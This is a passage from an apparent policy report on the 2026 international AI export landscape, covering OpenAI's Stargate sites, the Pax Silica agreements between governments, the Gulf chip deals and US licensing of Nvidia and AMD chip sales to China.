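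Work on the first phase continued anyway. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is preparing the next phase. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the completion on December 8. The buildings are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before customers use them. OpenAI wanted this capacity running in 2026, which left about three weeks from December 8.

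G42 provides the site's buildings, the American partners run the computers, and the US government decides whether the chips can go there. OpenAI's models process the Emirati government's data on machines inside the country. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives an example from before the Stargate buildings were ready. Abu Dhabi has converted some of its regulations into a form that AI can read, and OpenAI's models help officials check applications against them, beginning with food imports. The models run on GPUs in Emirati data centers. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it.

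OpenAI owns the models, but serving them locally requires loading a copy of the weights onto chips within reach of the host government, however well protected that copy is. Amodei worries about this situation. OpenAI's control over access protects reasonably well against theft by an employee or contractor. It would be less useful against a state that seized the building, though that state would lose future models, technical support and probably its next shipment of chips.

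### Stargate Norway

Norway should have been an easy partner for a program about democratic AI, since Freedom House gives it one of the highest freedom scores in the world. The planned data center site, the port of Narvik, also has a cool climate and cheap hydropower. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, from July 2025, set out plans for 230 megawatts of capacity, with another 290 megawatts later, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British company that builds data centers and rents out their chips, and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were each to own half of the site.

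OpenAI's role was much smaller than the project's name suggested. It welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or customer for some of the computing power, and planned to talk to Norwegian officials about further cooperation. The project was mainly an arrangement among companies, and OpenAI did not mention any investment by Norway's government in American data centers. Norway would provide the site and the electricity, while Aker and Nscale would work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to the chips.

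In January 2026 OpenAI was still calling Stargate Norway its "first European infrastructure deployment" and said the site anchored Europe's democratic AI network. Three months later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never finalized an agreement with Nscale. Microsoft took 30,000 more Nvidia chips at Narvik, adding to its earlier $6.2 billion commitment there.

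OpenAI says it is going ahead in Norway. A spokesperson told ITPro for *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* that it would get computing power there through Microsoft, as it does in other countries. That may well be true, but OpenAI would then be buying from Microsoft, which is itself Nscale's customer. Nscale now owns the data center outright, with Aker as its largest shareholder, and Microsoft will rent the new chips from 2027. Microsoft can therefore decide which models the chips run and whose data they process, subject to its contract and the law, so Norway has an American-run AI site but not the partnership that OpenAI had advertised.

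OpenAI has paused its British project, Stargate UK. *Introducing Stargate UK* (September 2025) had committed the company only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. Some of the GPUs would go to Cobalt Park in north-east England. In April 2026 OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would proceed once conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy were right (*OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), the regulatory problem was Britain's treatment of AI and copyright, and OpenAI gave no date for resuming.

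Britain's high industrial electricity prices can't fully explain why OpenAI paused Stargate UK, because OpenAI did not sign a contract in Narvik either, and power there is among the cheapest in Europe. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties may have been behind the decision, and Bloomberg notes that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before an expected share listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* puts the cut at more than half, from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion. It also reports, citing Bloomberg, that Google is taking Nscale's London data center. Other American companies evidently found European sites worth renting, so OpenAI's finances are the more likely reason.

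The retreat did little harm to American policy if winning means market share, since American companies will still rent the chips. It matters more if winning means a coalition lead, because the program's most advanced hardware project is now in an autocracy, while OpenAI has no direct contract at either of these sites in democratic Europe. There is no sign that OpenAI preferred this outcome. The Gulf had a state-backed company willing to pay for the buildings, while Norway and Britain were relying on OpenAI to become a paying tenant.

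### Chile and Estonia

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in California on November 17, 2026. Constantin reports that the two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork, train civil servants, and offer technical advice and mentoring to Chilean start-ups. The agreement does not involve a data center. A joint team will choose the goals and write a first work plan.

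The memorandum is not binding. It contains no investment or purchase commitment, and the parties will decide later what each will provide. OpenAI says the Commerce Department's exports program supports the partnership, and calls itself an anchor partner of that program. The government's full-stack export drive and OpenAI's private one therefore overlap in an agreement to train officials. Training may be a sensible way to start, since a ministry that has never used AI doesn't need its own computing infrastructure, but neither side should count the agreement as an export yet.

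OpenAI controls the model in Chile, and the memorandum gives the government no AI hardware of its own. The details still to be settled include where the ministry's data will go and who can read it. Chile has given very little in return so far. OpenAI gets a government customer it can cite elsewhere in Latin America and a head start if the ministry later decides to buy. Chile could withdraw and lose almost nothing, which also means that it has little leverage over how OpenAI treats it.

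Chile's national AI plan has 177 actions across 14 ministries, so its work with OpenAI is a small part of what it intends to do. The country is therefore not close to building its government around one American supplier.

Estonian teachers are using OpenAI's software, whereas no one in Norway or Britain is using the Stargate sites. In February 2025, before the Countries program existed, OpenAI agreed with Estonia's government to bring ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, to secondary schools. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, every secondary school had it and more than 60% of teachers used it each week to plan lessons, grade work and teach, though these figures don't show whether students learn more.

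A country could also become tied to OpenAI as its teachers get used to building lessons around one product. This lock-in is probably weaker than with chips, because teachers can plan lessons with another chatbot. But a school without its own hardware or model weights has no backup if its supplier or the US government ends the service.

### What Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic offer

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted sovereign AI for longer than OpenAI has. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he told governments that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. Nvidia sells governments or local cloud companies the chips and software to do this. In August 2025, it told investors that it expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that financial year.

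Nvidia gives buyers more control than OpenAI does. They can own the machines, keep the data and choose any model, including a Chinese open-weight one. Nvidia also doesn't describe its chips as democratic, so it has less to justify when it sells them to Saudi Arabia. Under the coalition-lead logic, this is the least demanding offer, since buyers provide only money and can use the computing power as they like within the export licence.

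Microsoft sells cloud services with guarantees about who can access them. In June 2025 it introduced "sovereign cloud" products for Europe, in which customers can hold their own encryption keys and staff living in Europe must approve remote access by engineers elsewhere. It also works through local operators, including SAP's subsidiary Delos, which is supposed to provide OpenAI's models to German agencies. In April 2025, Microsoft had promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services.

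These promises respond to the fear that the US government might be a danger to customers. OpenAI's program hardly addresses that fear. The promises have limits, because a company can challenge a government order but has to comply if it loses. In June 2025, a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

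Anthropic is stricter about where frontier hardware should be. Amodei objects to large data centers in countries that are not democracies, and in September 2025 the company stopped serving firms with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. But in an internal memo that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, although he recognized that this would enrich dictators. He argued that taking their capital is less dangerous than giving them control over part of the AI supply chain.

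Anthropic also sells to undemocratic governments. In November 2025 it announced an education project with Rwanda, which Freedom House rates Not Free. The two companies therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest. Both will provide AI services to an autocracy, but Anthropic opposes putting a strategic amount of computing power there, while OpenAI has made such a site its flagship abroad.

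### Is it democratic AI?

The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties, and Freedom House scores it 18 out of 100. OpenAI said the partnership there was "rooted in democratic values", and later that it anchors the region's "democratic AI rails". Critics can fairly question what OpenAI means by "democratic" here.

OpenAI's answer relies on its definition of democratic AI, which depends on how the AI works and what people do with it. It also argues that many countries will adopt AI from somewhere, and presents its program as a choice for those that would otherwise use authoritarian versions designed to consolidate power. It adds that working closely with the US government is the best way to spread democratic AI, and that OpenAI keeps control over security. On this view, an Emirati student is better off with ChatGPT than with a chatbot that Chinese censors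 have approved, whoever governs the UAE.

This argument has some merit. People in autocracies also benefit from good medical information and tutoring, and Amodei himself wanted to extend the benefits of AI well beyond the democratic core. The fairest way to test OpenAI's answer is against its own three principles.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to AI that respects local laws and reflects local norms and values. That commitment is harmless in Norway, but Emirati law makes it a crime to mock the state or its rulers online. A chatbot that followed that law closely would have to refuse some of the questions that matter most in a democracy. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT refuses them in the UAE. But OpenAI has also promised to incorporate democratic principles, and an Emirati user will eventually ask a question on which it can't keep both promises.

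**No government use of AI to amass control.** The known uses are mild, and checking food import applications against published rules could make officials less arbitrary. The partners are harder to reconcile with this principle, because G42's chairman also directs the UAE's national security, and G42's subsidiary Inception42 has a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. Stan reports that the revised plan for the UAE's data centers includes space inside mountains for the most sensitive military work, though it is unclear whether any of that work would involve OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not mention any Emirati commitment on surveillance or civil liberties when it launched Stargate UAE.

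OpenAI reaches large Emirati organizations partly through Inception42, and the state investor Mubadala is a customer of both. Rivals can still sell in the UAE, as Microsoft does, but Inception42 seems unlikely to protect free competition when its chairman is the country's national security adviser.

The argument that China would otherwise supply the UAE is stronger for models than for data centers. If OpenAI had refused to serve the UAE, ministries there could have immediately used Chinese open-weight models, and K2-Think shows that Emirati developers are willing to build on them. But no Chinese supplier could have provided a gigawatt of comparable chips in 2025, so OpenAI and Washington had considerable bargaining power over the data center. They obtained investment and security controls, but have not announced any request for political concessions.

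OpenAI's answer justifies selling ChatGPT in the UAE, but it doesn't justify calling the country's largest data center democratic infrastructure. "American-controlled" would be more accurate, though still only partly true.

### Announced and built

Company announcements are a poor sample of what companies do. OpenAI decides which partnerships to publicize and when, and it has no reason to list the governments that turned it down or the talks that failed. Constantin mentions, for example, that Osborne has courted Canada for data centers, which is public only because reporters were following him. The terms that matter most for the five tests, such as who may inspect a site or what happens if Washington orders a cut-off, are usually in unpublished contracts.

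The figures also describe plans. The three sites in the table with a planned size in megawatts total 1,730 megawatts. Only the UAE's first 200 megawatts, about 12% of that total, have finished buildings, and these are still being commissioned. OpenAI spoke of up to 108,000 GPUs in Norway and Britain by the end of 2026, but it directly rents none of them.

Some of this was foreseeable. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* (2026) questions whether the British project was ever real. OpenAI had promised only to explore renting those GPUs, and its wording in Norway was equally careful. A signed lease, a named owner paying for construction, or an order for chips would have been better evidence that a project would be built than the name Stargate. The UAE project, which had an owner who was paying, is the one that produced buildings.

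It is also too early to read much into the failures. Large data centers often slip by a year or change tenants, OpenAI may yet return to Britain, and most of the other projects are barely a year old. The measurements that the Institute for Progress proposed for the exports program would work equally well here. For now, outsiders have to rely on press releases and the occasional correction by a reporter.

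## Agreements between governments: who joins and on what terms

Governments publish more of their AI agreements than companies do. Several of the published texts come from Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), a group of states that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. The US State Department leads the group, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on December 12, 2025.

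### The founding declaration

Seven governments signed the group's declaration that day, according to Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2025): the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates joined the first talks but signed later, though some analyses, such as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, also list them as founders.

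The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to frontier models and software, but its signatories promise very little. They "encourage", "support", "seek" and "believe in" various kinds of cooperation. They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full stack, which does not oblige anyone to supply a chip or a model. They also "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their respective policies on keeping technology from rivals, so each country keeps its own export controls. Japan, for example, does not promise to adopt America's.

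MDDI describes the declaration as non-binding. The declaration creates no secretariat or budget and has no rules for admitting or expelling members. The signatories don't mention China, but they object to overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices", which are standard American complaints about Chinese industry. They base the partnership on trust, shared interests and complementary industrial strengths, and don't mention democracy or human rights.

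### How the group grew

Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth signatories in January 2026, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and India signed in February. Finland, Greece, the Philippines and Sweden had joined by the time Norway signed in May. In remarks quoted in Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026), Helberg welcomed Norway for its pension fund, the largest in the world, and its reserves of critical minerals, rather than for being a democracy.

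The largest group joined around a summit in June. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union among the newcomers. By November, Italy, Paraguay and Portugal had also joined, for a total of 26 countries and the EU.

The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that Taiwan, the home of TSMC, supported the declaration in January 2026. But Taiwan is not a full signatory, presumably because most governments don't recognize it as a state. Canada is only an observer, although it is a democracy, a US treaty ally and rich in minerals.

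The members don't all want the same thing from the group. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to its "tech sovereignty". The Asia Society reports that Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and wants countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States instead. The founding declaration is loose enough for both sides to sign without settling this disagreement.

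### Light regulation and joint exports

At the June summit, governments could also sign a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts 35 signatories to this statement and 25 to the founding declaration, so some countries endorsed the American view of regulation without joining the supply-chain group.

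The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation and aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes this as a commitment to favor growth over strict regulation. The wording is softer, since a government could claim that almost any AI law was good for innovation. But American diplomats can quote the statement when a signatory proposes strict rules. Executive Order 14320 called for this form of support, among others, in which a partner helps by removing obstacles to American AI.

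The signatories also plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack." If they did export it jointly, they would become producers as well as customers, an arrangement closer to Amodei's democratic core than anything in the AI exports program. Commerce would first have to relax the program's rules on who may lead a consortium.

Like the founding declaration, the statement leaves out democracy. The shared values it names are entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law.

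### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten members (the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE) signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Open Magazine, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign a week later, but there is no clear sign that they have.

According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree that sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, know-how and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications systems and the digital platforms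 that coordinate them.

This is more specific than the founding declaration, and common definitions are a sensible place to start, since two countries can't coordinate controls on "sensitive technology" if they mean different things by it. The declaration also proposes five working groups, on:

- policies that favor innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- supply-chain cooperation across the stack
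- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

None of the five covers safety research or what the members should do with a lead. The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies against undue access to sensitive technology, but leaves those policies to each country. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration imposes no new trade restrictions or treaty-like obligations.

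| Text | Signatories | Main undertaking | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first; 26 countries and the EU by November 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains; try to give trusted partners access to the full stack | No |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Favor regulation that promotes growth; explore joint exports | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Use common definitions of what to protect; coordinate through working groups | No |

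The State Department has proposed funding to accompany the agreements. In March 2026 it announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, and hoped that private and sovereign investors would add more. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala as proposed investors. In August the department offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo with cryptography and AI, beginning in Panama, and gave applicants eight days to bid.

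Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress has appropriated, how much of it the department has spent, or whether anyone has won the Panama award. Even the full $250 million would pay for only perhaps one or two percent of a leading-edge chip factory.

### The Gulf agreements

The agreements with Gulf states involve much larger numbers. In May 2025, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and announced investment deals in all three, along with an AI partnership in Abu Dhabi that includes the Stargate UAE project. The table shows what each side has announced. Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, and QAI is Qatar's.

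| Country | Chips | Investment or trade pledge | Export authorizations announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year through 2027, a fifth of them for G42 | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42, and of 60,400 older A100s for Microsoft |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand over five years for Humain | $600 billion, later almost $1 trillion | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
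| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028, a third of them for QAI | Partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion | Chip agreement dates from November 2026 |

The UAE chip figure comes from a Reuters report on preliminary terms, and neither government published it. Microsoft received its licences in September 2025, but Commerce did not approve the sales to G42 and Humain until November, six months after Trump's visit. Under the reported terms, G42 would get about 100,000 chips a year, so its authorization covered roughly a third of one year's share.

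In May 2025, the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, including protections against diversion, and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to the sales to G42 and Humain. For Qatar, it lists rules on physical and remote access and "know your customer" checks, which require a data center's operator to verify who is using it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

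American companies will operate the data centers that get the other 200,000 chips in Qatar. QAI's 100,000 chips would equal the doubled ceiling for a middle-tier country under Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. They would probably far exceed it in computing power, because the ceiling was set in H100s and Nvidia's newer chips are several times faster. Still, 300,000 chips over about two years would be only about 5% of the number Nvidia shipped from one chip generation in the year to autumn 2025, so the Qatar deal alone would not shrink the American lead by much.

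The investment pledges are less reliable than the chip figures. Qatar's $1.2 trillion pledge is more than five times its annual GDP, and it includes trade and other business as well as direct investment in the United States. Nobody has published a schedule that Washington could use to hold Qatar to the pledge.

Some parts of these deals are legally binding. Once Commerce issues a licence, the exporter must follow its conditions, and breaking them is an offence under American law. A promise to authorize exports, such as the one to Qatar, is not yet binding in this way. The firmest obligations in the Gulf deals therefore fall on the companies that ship the chips and run the data centers. The Gulf governments have mostly made political promises, which Washington can enforce only by refusing further licences.

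### Technology deals with allies

In autumn 2025 the United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. These memorandums of understanding state what the governments intend to do but create no legal duties. The British deal covers AI, civil nuclear power and quantum computing, and includes joint work between the two countries' AI security institutes. The Japanese and Korean deals include plans to cooperate on AI exports and on enforcing protections for sensitive technology.

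The British deal showed how little such a text guarantees. The two governments had agreed that it would take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. In December 2025, three months after signing the agreement, Washington suspended it, reportedly out of frustration over British food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. Trade disputes could therefore hold up cooperation on AI security even between close allies.

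Japan and South Korea also pledged investments of $550 billion and $350 billion in 2025, under separate trade agreements, in exchange for lower American tariffs. In a sense they were trading support for benefits, but the benefit was relief from tariffs that Washington had itself imposed, and AI was a small part of the exchange.

These allies didn't have to negotiate for advanced chips, because American companies can sell to them without a licence. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and largest companies, almost as many as Commerce later promised Qatar. Old allies therefore get easier terms on hardware than Gulf customers, in line with the coalition-lead logic. Those terms come from export rules that predate Trump's return to office, and neither Pax Silica nor the Technology Prosperity Deals improved them.

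### Who the members are

The table below sorts the 25 countries that have joined the United States in Pax Silica by their rating in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (columns) and their main contribution to the AI supply chain (rows). The choice of main contribution is a judgment, since many countries make more than one. An asterisk marks a country with no mutual defense treaty with the United States.

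| Main contribution | Free | Partly Free | Not Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design, chips, or equipment and materials for making them | Germany, Israel*, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom | Singapore* | |
| Chip packaging and electronics | Costa Rica, Portugal | India*, Philippines | |
| Minerals | Argentina, Australia, Chile | | Kazakhstan* |
| Capital, energy or data centers | Norway | Paraguay | Qatar*, UAE* |
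| Networks, ports and trade routes | Finland, Greece, Panama, Sweden | | |
| No obvious role | | El Salvador | |

Seventeen of the 25 are rated Free, 19 are treaty allies, and 24 have a recognizable place in the supply chain. These totals are not directly comparable, because even a randomly chosen group would include some democracies, some allies and many suppliers.

Judged by the share of each kind of country that joined, alliance with the United States predicts membership better than democracy does. The United States has mutual defense treaties with about 50 countries, and about 37% of them have signed, compared with about 4% of all other countries. About 20% of countries rated Free have signed, compared with 7% of the rest. The six Latin American members are allies under the old Rio Treaty, which is a rather loose alliance. If that treaty is excluded, 36% of allies have signed, compared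 with 8% of other countries.

No one can run the same calculation for the supply chain, because almost every country contributes something to it. One could probably stretch the category to include El Salvador. Canada, Malaysia and Mexico have obvious roles but have not signed.

Even so, place in the supply chain seems to best describe how Washington chose members. It accounts for the five that are neither Free nor treaty allies (India, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE), all of which bring minerals, money, energy or industrial capacity. It also fits the founders. Durante, an academic at the National University of Singapore, told Fortune (2025) that Japan and South Korea were included for semiconductors, Australia for minerals, Israel for high-end AI and defense technology, and Britain for its role in standards and intelligence. The reasons Helberg gives, as with Norway, are also consistent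 with this explanation.

Alliance with the United States explains the later members better. Seven of the eight countries that joined in June are treaty allies, and several of them have modest roles in AI. By then the State Department may simply have been recruiting friendly governments. Democracy is the weakest of the three explanations. The group seems to include many democracies mainly because America's allies and the world's advanced manufacturers are mostly democratic.

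CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls the criteria for joining unclear and the commitments vague. Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused and excludes important countries such as Canada and Mexico, although he considers it the best available forum of its kind. China objects to the whole idea. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicizes the AI supply chain. The group is not especially small, with 26 countries on five continents, but the newspaper is right that the members left China out when they formed it.

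### Why admit autocracies?

The administration's main reason for including countries such as Qatar and the UAE is that the members need any country that controls an important part of the supply chain, whatever its form of government. Helberg told the Financial Times, as Open Magazine reports, that chip designers, chipmaking machines and shipping ports are often spread over several countries. David Sacks also argued in 2025 that if Washington refused to sell chips to the Gulf states, they would buy from Huawei.

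Officials also value loyalty. After Iran's attacks on the Gulf in spring 2026, Helberg praised the UAE's "courage", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). At the June summit, he also held what Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes as the first three-way economic dialogue between the United States, Israel and the UAE.

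Amodei makes the main objection, that a large stock of advanced chips gives an autocratic government power it may later use against its own people or the coalition. The known security terms address only part of this risk. Physical security and customer checks make it harder for a Chinese company to access the chips, but they do little to restrain the host government. When the customer is QAI, for example, a "know your customer" check will only confirm that the user is Qatar's national AI company. The 200,000 chips in American-run data centers are a smaller worry, because the operator could refuse a customer or shut down the service unless the host government took control by force.

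How much this matters depends on how important the hosted chips become. A few percent of the world's supply would not let Qatar compete at the frontier, but it would be plenty for domestic surveillance, which needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. The supply-chain argument is a fairly good response to the worry about competition, but it barely addresses surveillance. Sacks's argument about Huawei is also weaker than it sounds, because China has so few AI chips to export.

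### Membership and exchange

Amodei's version of the coalition could admit a monarchy if it met standards on repression and civil liberties. Pax Silica falls short of this because its founding declaration has no such standards. Qatar and the UAE were able to join because of their money and energy, without any public commitment on either issue.

The results of the exchange test are more mixed. None of the agreements calls for support for a democratic strategy, so they all fail the strict reading. The loose reading accepts help with American chip controls, and the UAE passes it because it promised to align its regulations. Qatar partly passes. It accepts security conditions on the chips it receives, but Commerce's announcement mentions no wider promise to enforce American controls and focuses on investment and America's trade surplus with Qatar. The San Francisco Declaration also partly passes,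 since its signatories favor stronger enforcement, but only of their own policies.

A real exchange would also give supporters something that others don't get, but signing evidently doesn't earn a country chips or protect its access to models. Saudi Arabia has a chip deal even though it has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Singapore has signed both the declaration and the San Francisco text, and four days after the second signing the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going there. At the June summit, members celebrated their partnership while allies were still denied access to two American frontier models.

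### Promises and deliveries

These texts record what governments said they would do. Bean, who wants Pax Silica to succeed, finds few tangible results so far and urges the administration to have concrete investments, mineral purchase agreements or appropriations to show by the group's first anniversary in December 2026.

The most visible project is a planned industrial hub in the Philippines, roughly the size of 3,000 football fields. The Philippine government has signed the declaration, but *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against the hub on the weekend of the San Francisco signing. The country's signature is even less binding because voters may replace the government that gave it.

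The texts can also understate how closely governments cooperate. The Netherlands restricted exports of its most advanced chipmaking machines to China years before it joined Pax Silica, and those restrictions did more to keep China behind than anything in the group's three declarations.

Licences and shipments would be better evidence, but little information about them is public. American law keeps the details of individual export licences confidential unless the government decides that publishing them is in the national interest. The public therefore learns of a licence mainly when the Commerce Department or a company announces it, as Microsoft did for the UAE, and even then rarely learns how many of the licensed chips arrived.

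## Chip sales to China and the size of the lead

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish unusually detailed Commerce Department licensing records on AI chips for China, as described in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Commerce had approved the sale of 879,868 chips made by Nvidia and its American competitor AMD in about six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

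Chip sales to China bear directly on whether US policy keeps China behind in AI. The US government still bars Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's newest chips, but since summer 2025 it has let them buy weaker or older ones and has asked for a share of the revenue.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the Biden administration's October 2023 limits on chip sales to China. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text.

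In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July, after the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, the company applied to resume sales. John Moolenar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, according to the technology site Wccftech.

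In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The arrangement brought in little money because Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The table compares these chips with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule set its country ceilings in total processing performance (TPP).

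| Chip | TPP | Share of B200's TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 7% | 4.0 | Licences since summer 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | 33% | 3.2 | Not an American product |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 44% | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 58% | 6.0 | Case by case since January 2026 |
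| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 100% | 8.0 | Commerce presumes refusal |

The H200 has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20, and it beats Huawei's chip on both measures. The H200 is still well behind the best American hardware, and Nvidia has released faster chips since the B200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Until then the bureau, which handles export licences for Commerce, had presumed that it would refuse applications for such chips. It now reviews them case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes a second, limits that the MI325X only just meets. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

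- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from chips for them
- total shipments of the product to China will be no more than half the number shipped to customers in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own users and keep unauthorized ones off the chips
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export

Unlike the rules of the AI exports program, the first condition addresses the worry that exports leave American labs with fewer chips. The second is looser than it may look, because it bases the Chinese limit on how many chips Americans have bought, so a popular product has a high limit. For all 879,868 approved chips to ship, American customers would need to have received at least 1.76 million of the same products.

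The testing requirement also means that chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States on their way to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the US government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. It can therefore collect its 25% as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

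Many in Congress disliked the new policy. At a hearing that week, Mast said that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to China, the Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for his AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block such exports and ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

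### What reached China in 2026

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but none had received any chips. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

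By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was blocking imports of the H200. It loosened the block only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent took the first substantial deliveries. Most of the chips that each company had American permission to buy still had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that they were to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

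Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, which ended in late October. It has since stopped shipping them, and its forecast includes no further sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the approved number. The government's 25% would come to about $600 million.

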